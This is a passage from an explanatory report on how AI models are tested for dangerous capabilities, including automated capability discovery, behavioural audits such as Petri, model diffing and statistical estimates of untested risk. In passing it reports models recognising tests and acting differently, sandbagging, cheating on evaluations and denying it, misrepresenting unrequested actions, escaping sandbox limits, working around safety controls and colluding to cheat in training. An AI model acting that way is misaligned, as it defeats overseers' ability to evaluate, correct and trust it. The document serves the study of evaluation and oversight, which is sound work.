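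The testers lose much of their advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or somebody steals them. They can also lose it gradually as tokens get cheaper. They may never have had an advantage against a hostile government with its own experts. Further training also works only when the testers have examples to train on. They can use known software flaws to bring out a model's skill with similar ones, but they have no examples of a kind of flaw that nobody has discovered, so elicitation is weakest for unknown risks.

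A model may also recognize a test and behave differently, or deliberately do badly on it. When Anthropic recreated one of its 2026 security incidents in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated.

### Do warning signs come first?

The second premise matters because developers want to stop before they have built something dangerous. A developer might decide, for example, that a model has to be able to exploit simple flaws before it can attack a whole network. The developer could then test regularly for the simpler skill and add protections when it appears.

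Barnett and Thiergart describe several ways that testing for a simpler precursor skill could fail to warn of a dangerous one. The dangerous skill might emerge before the next scheduled test. Both skills might appear together because they depend on the same underlying improvement. Or the supposed precursor might not be necessary for the dangerous skill. A better scaffold can also improve both skills at once, without any new training.

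In cybersecurity, the precursors did appear before the dangerous capabilities in 2026, but the warning was very short, as it was with the Firefox exploits. Opus 4.6 got halfway through The Last Ones on average, and Mythos Preview later finished it.

People disagree about whether the jump was unusual. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The Frontier Model Forum wrote that leading models' capabilities "remain on trend". One of its examples is Mythos Preview's perfect score on Cybench, but a perfect score on an old benchmark can't show how far ahead a model is. Epoch AI also found that some early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Epoch AI's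 estimate seems the better guide for exploit writing, since it includes newer and harder benchmarks. If it is right, a developer that scheduled its tests by the old trend would have expected this level of skill about seven months later than it arrived.

Precursors are less useful for unknown risks because testers choose them by working backwards from a danger they have already named. Someone may still be measuring a precursor of an unnamed danger by accident, and might notice when that skill starts to improve quickly. This is a good reason to track many skills, including some with no obvious connection to harm.

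Even a precursor that appears on time may not help if the danger comes from the model itself. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a powerful model with harmful goals could do damage during training or while the developer's staff use it. A test just before release would then come too late.

### Can a test make a model look too dangerous?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that evaluations can also overstate risk. A test measures what a model can do, but risk also depends on how often attackers would use that ability and how much harm it would cause. Attackers adopt a tool if it saves money, lets them reach more victims, requires less skill or helps them avoid detection. A capability that offers none of these advantages may never matter in practice.

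Their main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint center saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and researchers had shown that language models write good phishing emails. Another group's count fell suddenly after a service that gave away internet domain names shut down, which suggests that scammers had depended more on cheap domains than on good prose. The computer scientist Cormac Herley had argued years earlier that some scammers write unconvincing emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, tests of how well a model writes a convincing email measured the wrong skill.

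Lukošiūtė and Swanda also ran their own test, using 100 realistic requests that an attacker might make to a chatbot. The three models, all from 2024 or earlier, complied with at least 90% of the requests and got between 33% and 55% of the answers right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate, because an attacker already had to know a fair amount to ask useful questions, and the answers sped up familiar techniques without making new ones possible.

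A high score can also mislead if the model cheated. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it, and that the models didn't reliably admit to it when asked. A model that gets the answer by exploiting a mistake in the test environment may not be able to do the intended task. But hackers also look for unplanned ways through computer systems, so cheating may reveal a different capability from the one being tested.

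The case for calm is weaker after 2026. Lukošiūtė and Swanda listed developments that would raise their concern, including software that automated the work of a ransomware attack after the first break-in, particularly if anyone could download it. Models can now finish The Last Ones, which tests much of that work. Models that anyone can download are also catching up with closed ones. AISI found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models from four to seven months before. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Defenders may therefore have only about half a year after a closed model is tested before attackers can run something similar on their own computers, with the safeguards removed.

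Still, there is good evidence that test results exaggerate what the models can do outside the laboratory. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI agents in realistic simulated networks and found that their results varied from one run to the next. The agents triggered honeypots, fake targets that defenders set up to catch intruders, and often missed less obvious ways in. The paper concluded that they could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. This fits AISI's results well, since three successes in ten attempts is impressive for a machine, but a criminal who relied on it would be taking a risk and might get only one chance before being detected.

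The evidence from real software is mixed too. In April 2026, when selected companies got access to Mythos Preview, 21 notable organizations reported 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 average, and in May they reported 262% more, according to Epoch AI. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, so some of the increase may have come from more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was less clear.

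Lukošiūtė and Swanda are right that nobody should read a score as an estimate of risk. But their verdict of "moderate" was about chatbots answering questions in early 2025, and it doesn't apply to agents that can attack a network by themselves. Their advice to judge the likely use and harm before building a test is also a problem for unknown risks, because nobody can estimate how many criminals would adopt an attack that no one has imagined. They discuss this objection, including the argument that broad tracking of capabilities can give early warning, and reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. That is a fair answer for people deciding which defences to build first, but people looking for dangers that aren't yet on any list would do better to spend part of the testing budget on skills whose misuse nobody can yet describe.

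## Can AI systems discover capabilities that people did not think to test?

Testers can only track a skill after somebody has thought of it. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a method in which an AI "scientist" model invents tasks and a "subject" model attempts them. One model can play both roles. The aim is to find skills and failures that the makers of ordinary tests did not think to include.

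### How Automated Capability Discovery works

The method keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with a few trivial ones, such as having the subject repeat "Hello, world!" exactly. Each entry is a "task family", a short program that contains two versions of the task, instructions for the subject, and a rule for scoring the answer. For "Hello, world!", the rule requires an exact match. If no simple rule would work, as with a short story, the program uses GPT-4o to judge the answer.

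Each round has five steps:

1. The scientist receives some tasks from the archive and writes the code for a new family.
2. It sees how the subject does on a trial run and can revise the code several times, to fix errors or change the difficulty.
3. Software finds the five most similar tasks in the archive. GPT-4o decides whether the new family is "interestingly new" compared with them, and the program discards it if not.
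4. The subject attempts the task five times, writing out its reasoning, and passes if it succeeds at least 60% of the time.
5. The program stores the task with its result, and the next round begins.

GPT-4o, acting as the scientist, wrote a task family in which the subject had to reverse the word order of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalize each word and replace "dog" with "cat". The family passed the novelty check. GPT-4o, now acting as the subject, reversed and capitalized the words but did not replace "dog". Nobody had asked for a test of whether it would skip the last of three instructions. The archive recorded the failure, and the record was available to the scientist when it wrote later tasks.

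### The GPT-4o study

Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o in both roles. Of the task families generated, 1,330 passed the novelty check, and software sorted them into 25 clusters, including legal texts, recipes, code and geometry. By the automatic scoring, GPT-4o passed all 41 legal tasks but only 55% of the 31 advanced mathematics tasks. The run cost $450, or about 34 cents for each task family that passed the novelty check. The paper's figure of about 10 cents per task is actually the cost per round.

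Crowd workers who had used language models checked the results, and judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. To compare the workers' scoring with the automatic scoring, Lu and colleagues used a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × *precision* × *recall* ÷ (*precision* + *recall*)

Precision is the share of answers the automatic judge passed that people also passed. Recall is the share of answers people passed that the judge also passed. Suppose people pass 80 of 100 answers, the judge passes 85, and 71 answers are in both groups. Precision is then 84%, recall is 89% and F1 is 0.86, the score Lu and colleagues found.

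That is good agreement, though a high F1 is easier to get when most answers are right. In this example, a judge that passed all 100 answers would score 0.89. Lu and colleagues describe their F1 graphs as class-balanced, which should limit the problem. It is more worrying that people passed far fewer answers as tasks got harder, while the automatic judge passed about as many. Agreement was weakest on tasks that people rated "very difficult". The people may also have been wrong, since they had at most two minutes per task. A new capability is likely to appear first on tasks at the limit of a model's ability, where neither kind of scoring is reliable.

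Experts can miss mistakes too. One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight is a task that describes an object from the front, the side and above. From the side, it is a rectangle with a triangle on top. GPT-4o answered that it was a square pyramid, and the judge passed the answer, but a plain pyramid has no rectangle in its side view. The judge also marked GPT-4o wrong on a quadratic equation that the model had solved correctly.

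After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new, but we can't infer from this how many dangers remained.

### What one scientist leaves out

Lu and colleagues repeated a shorter version of the search three times from different random starting points and got a similar spread of tasks each time. They see this consistency as a strength because it gives each model a stable "signature". But it also limits a search for unknown dangers, since running the same scientist model again will mostly produce similar tasks.

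Switching the scientist, the model that invents the tasks, to Claude Sonnet 3.5 helped more. It produced 2,873 tasks that passed the novelty check, in 46 clusters. Many were similar to GPT-4o's, but others covered odd subjects such as quantum-inspired biology and alien languages. One cluster of 28 tasks dealt with quantum and post-quantum cryptography, a security topic that nobody had asked for. The automatic scoring gave a pass on 75% of these tasks, but a pass meant only that a written answer had met the scoring program's criteria. Nobody tested the answers on a real system.

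The subject model also could not have shown most of the dangerous capabilities that worry security researchers, because it gave a single text response of up to 1,000 tokens and had no tools. It could not have attempted anything like AISI's simulated attacks. Lu and colleagues leave tasks with tools to future work. One successor, *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), extends their prompts to evolve tasks and models together. It still prompts the scientist model for surprising capabilities and failures, which are not necessarily dangerous.

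Even deciding which results are surprising is hard. The crowd workers marked about 37% of tasks as surprising, which would leave roughly 490 of the 1,330 to examine. Lu and colleagues also asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, but it flagged trivial successes and missed failures that the researchers thought odd. They ended up picking the examples by hand and searching the web for each one. In the main text, they praise GPT-4o for solving what they describe as a new variant of Einstein's riddle with 17 clues. The version in their appendix, however, has the 15 standard clues of the zebra puzzle, which has been in print since the 1960s, so a model could have solved it from memory.

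They recommend using the method to "augment, not replace" existing safety tests.

### Choosing the next test

If some results predict others, running every task that a scientist model proposes is wasteful. For example, a model that can solve linear equations can probably factor expressions too. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) uses such relationships to decide what to test next, an approach known as active learning. The scientist model, OpenAI's o4-mini, divided mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities and wrote 8,529 tasks. The researchers checked 180 of these tasks by hand and found that the automatic verification was correct for 165 of them.

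Software places the 78 capabilities on a map, with similar ones close together. After a few tests, a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the subject's score *f*(*x*) for every capability *x* on the map, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. The simplest rule is to test next

the untested *x* with the largest Var[*f*(*x*)]

where Var is the variance, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the estimates are 85%, give or take 3 points, for one skill and 60%, give or take 20, for another. The rule picks the skill with the 60% estimate, because its result would be more informative. Afkanpour and colleagues found that uncertainty fell faster if they instead chose the test expected to reduce the average uncertainty across the whole map.

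A map like this could have helped in the drug-discovery case. Designing harmless molecules and designing toxic ones would be close together on the map, so a high score on one would predict a high score on the other. But someone would first have had to include toxic-molecule design, and in this study the list of capabilities was complete before the search began. Afkanpour and colleagues hope to add capabilities during the search in future. The method also assumes that related skills have similar scores, so it could miss a model's isolated strength.

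Active learning can also save money on existing tests. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose which test questions are worth paying to label, and reports that a smaller model could guide the choice for a larger one. A developer could spend the savings on a wider search, though the method does not itself find new things to test.

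### Searching for variety

An automated attacker that finds one successful trick tends to repeat it with small changes. Quality-diversity search prevents this by sorting attacks into a grid by kind and keeping the best one found in each cell. Because the program compares each attack only with others of the same kind, it can keep a mediocre but unusual attack and develop it further.

Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, tried this on four models in a small study. The grid sorted attacks by persuasion strategy, how they disguised their text, and length, with six settings for each, giving 216 cells. The search filled 36 of them, or about 17%, and stopped filling new ones after about 20 of its 30 generations. It may never have tried the kinds of attack in the empty cells, so those cells don't show that the models would resist them.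 The automatic judge misjudged about 12% of a sample of 50 responses, mostly because it counted ambiguous answers as refusals.

The grid shows gaps that an ordinary list of attacks does not. But a person chose its axes, so the search can only find new combinations of known elements. Mitra's program also used one generic harmful request throughout, so it looked for ways around a model's refusals and could not discover what the model could do once it stopped refusing. Lu and colleagues similarly say that Rainbow Teaming, an earlier method of this kind, cannot create tasks that would reveal completely unknown capabilities.

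### Automated auditors

Some AI systems test other models by holding long conversations with them and looking for bad behaviour. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for this. A person writes a "seed", a short description of a situation. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the results of any tools that the tested model tries to use. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Another model reads the transcript and scores it. In the first release, Petri ran 111 seeds on 14 leading models and brought out deception, attempts to undermine human oversight, and help with misuse.

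Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seeds to 181. Two auditor models ran each seed, and three judge models scored the resulting 362 transcripts for each model tested. The audit found that Grok 4 had a pattern of taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when the simulated user asked. A seed does not have to specify such an outcome, so an auditor is more likely than a fixed test to find something unexpected.

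People still choose the situations. Anthropic's team gets ideas for seeds from real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. In January 2026 it added seeds about collusion between AI agents, months before it became public that OpenAI's models had set up a channel to cheat during training. Such a seed prompts an auditor to look for collusion. But the simulation would also have needed an impossible task and shared infrastructure that the models could exploit to reproduce what happened at OpenAI.

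Once somebody has named a behaviour, a related tool can measure how common it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that takes a researcher's description of a behaviour, invents situations that might bring it out, simulates them and scores the results. The researchers tested it on models they had instructed to behave in ten unusual ways. In nine cases, Bloom could tell the instructed model from the normal version. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal version did about as much. On 40 transcripts, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's scores. The results depended heavily on which model ran the conversations. GPT-5 barely brought out one of the planted behaviours, which Claude Opus 4.1 brought out clearly.

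Anthropic uses such audits before it releases a model, and says Petri has been part of its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that the company gave the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in May 2026. The company's own audits are larger. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of its methods, each model goes through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, and a judge scores roughly 30 aspects of its behaviour.

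The September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates what an audit adds and what it can miss. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the audit found that the model cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. But it was an outside tester who saw the model exploit a flaw in its isolated environment to read files it should not have reached, which Anthropic rated as low severity. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use caught the model working around safety controls in very rare cases. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. The card has a section on the audit's "potential blind spots".

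Models can recognize audits, as they can other tests. To make Petri more realistic, Anthropic rewrote its seeds and added a program that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of the test by a median of 47%. They also led the auditors to hide opportunities for misbehaviour among ordinary details, and some models failed to notice those opportunities.

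Test awareness has since become more common in Anthropic's newest models. In November, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) drew attention to results that the company had obtained by examining its models' internal activity. Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount a good audit result. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already acknowledged that test awareness might be more common than the company believed.

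### Comparing two models

A developer can also compare a new model with one that people already know well, without having to say in advance what differences to look for. Researchers call this model diffing, after the tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed.

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two models by their answers to the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real chatbot conversations. A language model noted the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar notes together, and the language model summed up each group as a hypothesis, such as "this version uses more tables". The researchers then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

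The method found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and mathematical notation in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. These changes are harmless, but the method found them without instructions to look for them.

Kempf and colleagues also tested their methods on models with planted behaviours. They found that one model, trained on risky financial advice, had started to give harmful advice, although this appeared in only 3.4% of the comparisons. They missed another model's assumption that its user was a woman, which few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out. A dangerous skill could stay hidden in the same way, since ordinary users seldom ask for a working exploit or a new toxin. Kempf and colleagues say their methods need much more testing before anyone relies on them alone for a safety audit.

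Examining a model's internal activity could reveal differences that don't appear in its answers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' internal activity before and after extra training on a narrow subject. The differences on the first few words of random text were enough to identify the subject. An auditor might therefore learn, without asking a model about viruses, that someone had trained it on virology. However, the result applies to narrow training, and the capabilities that surprise developers often come from very broad training.

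Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents a tool that compares models with different internal designs. The tool breaks each model's activity into thousands of "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognizable idea. It then separates the features both models share from those only one has. Researchers strengthen or suppress a feature and watch what changes. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed it, the model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. The tool found this feature in all five runs. It also found a feature in one of OpenAI's models that makes the model refuse to reproduce copyrighted text.

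Anthropic presents the political feature as the kind of "unknown unknown" that ordinary tests can miss. That description is generous, because the team chose to compare a Chinese model with an American one after earlier research had suggested that another Chinese model avoided politically sensitive topics. More interestingly, the tool found the feature without that information. But it also flagged thousands of others, and people had to work out which ones mattered. Only a small fraction may. When Anthropic published the work in March 2026, it had not used the tool on the most advanced models.

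### Has an automated search found a new security risk?

None of these studies reports a security risk that an automated search found and that experts then confirmed as new. They mostly report odd failures, forms of misbehaviour that researchers already worried about, and differences in style or politics. Laboratories may have found more and kept it secret. AI models have found new software flaws, as Claude did in Firefox, but people had told them to look for flaws, and the threat from such flaws was already well known.

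The lack of a confirmed case is only limited evidence that AI systems can't discover such capabilities, because the main experiment is old and used GPT-4o. That model could not have carried out the attacks that Mythos Preview later did, and it probably could not have proposed many of them. A stronger model in the scientist role, with tools and a large budget, might propose very different tasks.

A scientist model can still propose only tasks it can think of. This is less of a problem if it thinks of different things from people, as Mythos Preview did with one of its browser exploits. Shared blind spots are most dangerous when one model is both scientist and subject. A model hiding an ability could avoid proposing tasks that would reveal it.

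Somebody also has to recognize that a result is dangerous. A program like Lu and colleagues' could have recorded that the drug-discovery software was good at designing molecules to fit a score, and classified this as a chemistry capability without flagging it as a security risk.

At ten minutes each, a specialist could review all 1,330 of GPT-4o's tasks in about 220 hours. An AI screener could shorten the work. Suppose two of the tasks pointed to real dangers, and the screener caught 90% of dangers but also flagged 5% of harmless tasks. The specialist would then review about 68 tasks, in about 11 hours. But developers would have to train or check the screener on dangers that people already know, so it might not catch 90% of unfamiliar ones.

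Researchers could test the whole process by hiding a dangerous ability in a model, much as Kempf and colleagues planted harmful advice. They would then see whether a scientist model that knew nothing about the hidden ability proposed a task that revealed it, and whether a reviewer understood what the result meant. Lu and colleagues hid nothing in GPT-4o, so we cannot tell from their study how often the method would miss a dangerous capability.

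## How can anyone estimate what testing has not found?

Statistical methods can sometimes estimate how much a search could have missed, but they can't identify the missed dangers. Medical researchers use one such method to estimate how common a side effect could be when none appeared in a drug trial, and ecologists use another to estimate how many species they have yet to find. These estimates are reliable only if the tests resemble the conditions the AI will later face, which is hard to ensure in security.

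### When nothing has gone wrong

Suppose testers run a model 3,000 times and it never does the thing they fear. If the true rate of that behaviour is *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about

3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three and treat 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the rate. In this illustrative case the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A model with that rate would pass all 3,000 tests about 5% of the time, and would then misbehave about 1,000 times in a million uses.

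The bound is much higher when there are few tests. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at its 32-step simulated attack. If another model failed all ten, its success rate could still be as high as 26%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, since 3/*n* is a poor approximation for so few tests.) To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need to run 3 million tests without the model succeeding once.

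The rule assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from the same mix as real use, and that testers would recognize the event. Running one prompt 3,000 times gives a bound for that prompt only. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model under test. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance for the worst of 25 rewordings. A tester who ran the original wording 10,000 times would probably have seen no harmful answers and correctly put its rate below 3 in 10,000, but that bound would have been far too low for the worst rewording.

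Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used a stricter version of this reasoning in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They audited about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026, looking for misaligned behaviour outside the 20 categories they already tracked. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, and that the audit would catch any that appeared at least ten times. They could then be 95% sure of catching them all if each kind was common enough to appear about 20 times on average, which is 0.00286% of conversations, or about 1 in 35,000. The audit found no new kind, so on these assumptions any new kind was rarer than that.

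The limit of ten new kinds is a guess, but it has little effect on the threshold, which would rise by less than a fifth if the limit were 100. The assumption that the audit can detect a new kind after ten appearances matters much more. If the audit needed 100 appearances, the threshold would be about six times as high. The evidence that ten are enough comes from a single behaviour, which was fairly common. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught this before release.

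The sample also left out business accounts, coding agents and outside software that calls the model directly. Someone planning a serious cyberattack would probably use one of these instead of an ordinary chat.

### Counting what turned up only once

Another method estimates how often something new will turn up, without a guess about how many kinds exist. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked on it at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and Good published it in 1953, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). Suppose testers record *n* sessions with a model and sort them by what the model did. If *f*₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once, the chance that the next session shows an unseen kind is about

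*f*₁/*n*

To see why, we can remove one session and check whether its kind appears among the rest. It will be missing only if that session was the sole example of its kind, which is true of *f*₁ of the *n* sessions. So *f*₁/*n* is the share of sessions that would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

Suppose testers record 1,000 sessions and see 18 kinds of behaviour exactly once. The estimated chance that the next session will show a new kind is 18/1,000, or 1.8%, which is about one session in 56.

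The method assumes that the sessions are independent draws from the same mix as future ones. Even then, the guarantee is loose for small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the error that holds for any mix of kinds. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / *n*)

For 1,000 sessions this comes to 16 percentage points, so the testers could be sure only that the true figure was below about 18%. For a million sessions it is half a percentage point. These are worst-case bounds, and the actual error is usually much smaller.

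The estimate also depends on how the testers define a kind of attack. If they group attacks by the exact flaw each one uses, they might have 18 kinds that appeared once. If they group them by general technique, they might have only five that appeared once, and the estimate would fall to 0.5% for the same sessions.

### Insects in a forest and paths through a program

Software testers use programs called fuzzers, which feed huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to try to make it fail. Until recently, a tester who had run one for a week without finding a flaw had no good way to estimate how much risk remained.

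*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares testing a program to an ecologist collecting insects in a rainforest. Each input is like an insect, and the path it takes through the program's code is like its species. Most inputs follow a few common paths, but some follow a path that no other input has taken. The number of these rare paths gives a rough idea of how many paths testing has not yet found.

An input that caused the first failure would count as a new species, so the chance of a first failure can't be higher than the chance of finding any new species. For this reason, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats the Good–Turing estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose an error when no earlier input has.

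Böhme tested the approach on six security-critical programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the fuzzer ran more inputs. This was encouraging because the approach assumes that inputs are independent, whereas the fuzzer favoured inputs that had reached new code and built later ones from them.

Even a low estimated chance of failure can mean many failures if a program handles enough inputs. Böhme gives the example of a client who wants at most a 1 in 100 million chance of failure per input. At the time, Google's OSS-Fuzz programme was running about 10 trillion inputs a day on more than 50 projects, or up to 200 billion for each. At that volume, a flaw at the client's limit would cause about 2,000 failures a day.

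*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extended the idea to deployed machine learning systems. It estimates how often a system will meet situations for which it has too few examples or none.

### What a model knows but has not shown

Statisticians can also estimate how many new kinds a longer search would find. If *f*₂ kinds appeared twice, *f*₃ appeared three times and so on, then a further *t* × *n* observations should bring about

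*t* *f*₁ − *t*² *f*₂ + *t*³ *f*₃ − …

new kinds. In the example of 1,000 sessions, suppose 18 kinds appeared once, eight twice and three three times, and ignore the later terms. Another 1,000 sessions (*t* = 1) should bring 18 − 8 + 3 = 13 new kinds. But for another 10,000 sessions, the formula gives 180 − 800 + 3,000 = 2,380. That is absurd, because a 1.8% chance per session, which can only fall as testers see more, would bring at most about 180. Statisticians therefore smooth the formula by giving the later terms less weight.

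Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a smoothed version to estimate how much knowledge language models have that testing has not shown. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems, then checked the answers against reference sites and merged different names for the same theorem. ChatGPT-3.5 named 868 theorems, while the newer GPT-4o named 702. But the pattern of rare answers suggested that GPT-4o had more theorems still unseen, and the team estimated its total at 1,189, compared with 1,064 for ChatGPT-3.5.

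This could matter for security, since the model that shows fewer dangerous skills in testing might have more of them. But the totals aren't reliable. Li and colleagues checked their method by hiding part of the data and predicting it, which worked well for up to three times as many further queries as they had used. The published totals are predictions for 100 times as many. Some are impossible, such as the estimates for Mistral-7B of 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 human diseases of all kinds, although the first group is part of the second.

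Dangerous skills are also harder to count than theorems. Li and colleagues say their method suits knowledge that software can check and sort, and note that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it. They expect even the techniques in a mathematical proof to be hard to identify automatically. A new kind of attack would also be hard to identify this way.

The share of new proposals in Lu and colleagues' study of automated capability discovery, about 20% at the end, is not a Good–Turing estimate of what remained to be found. The scientist model's proposals were meant to differ from earlier tasks, so they were not independent. The model also generated them itself, so they were not a sample of real use. The share could stay high if the model kept producing odd word puzzles unrelated to any dangerous skill, and it could fall to zero if the model stopped producing new kinds of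 task while many dangers remained undiscovered.

### From a small test to a large deployment

Sometimes testers know which behaviour they fear, but it is too rare to appear in a small test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. When Angell and colleagues took only the most likely answer from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they generated 10,000 answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests.

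Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small chances to make forecasts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define a query's elicitation probability, *p*, as the chance that the query brings out the behaviour. Most queries have a tiny *p*, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest *p*. A larger deployment is more likely to include a query with a very high *p*.

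The method has four steps:

1. Measure *p* for a few hundred test queries.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *ψ* is the score that only one query in *n* reaches.
4. Extend the line to a larger *n* and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. The highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is nearly straight at the extreme end. Jones and colleagues assume that the Gumbel pattern applies and then check the forecasts.

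The numbers in this example are invented:

| Queries | Chance that the worst one brings out the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

If testers asked each of the 1,000 queries once, almost certainly none would work. But the measured chances suggest that the larger deployment would include a query that works about once in 60 tries.

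Many small chances can also add up. The chance of at least one bad answer from *n* queries is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, this comes to 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on versions of Claude from 2024. They used between 100 and 1,000 test queries to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. Forecasts of the combined risk for up to 500,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

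Some forecasts of the worst query were much further off. The average error was a factor of about 50, so if 72% were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The average difference was less than two percentage points, so many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake in a safety test, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

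To save money, the team mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, although it can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller test that sampled full answers, the average error was only about a factor of 1.5. Angell and colleagues have since found a way to measure full answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect harmful answers from it, and correct for how much more likely the altered model was to give each one. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. Outsiders can't use this method on most leading models because it requires access to the weights.

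All this work forecasts behaviour that someone has already defined.

### Attackers don't sample at random

If one prompt in a million brings out a dangerous answer, a million ordinary users who send one prompt each will get about one such answer between them. An attacker who finds that prompt can use it every day and sell it to others. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who did not adapt to the model's answers, and assumed that later queries would come from the same mix as the test queries.

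Red teamers search more like attackers, but they can't turn their successes into a probability because they look for prompts that work. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, offer a compromise. Their program starts with random prompts, keeps those that come closest to the unwanted behaviour, varies them and repeats the process. If one prompt in ten passes each of four stages, the behaviour has a probability of

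0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

Eshra and colleagues used this to estimate how often 12 models produced extremely long answers, sometimes from only 200 runs. But the prompts were artificial strings of word fragments, and the estimates varied substantially when the team generated the strings differently. They say their results are useful for comparing models but should not be read as rates in real use.

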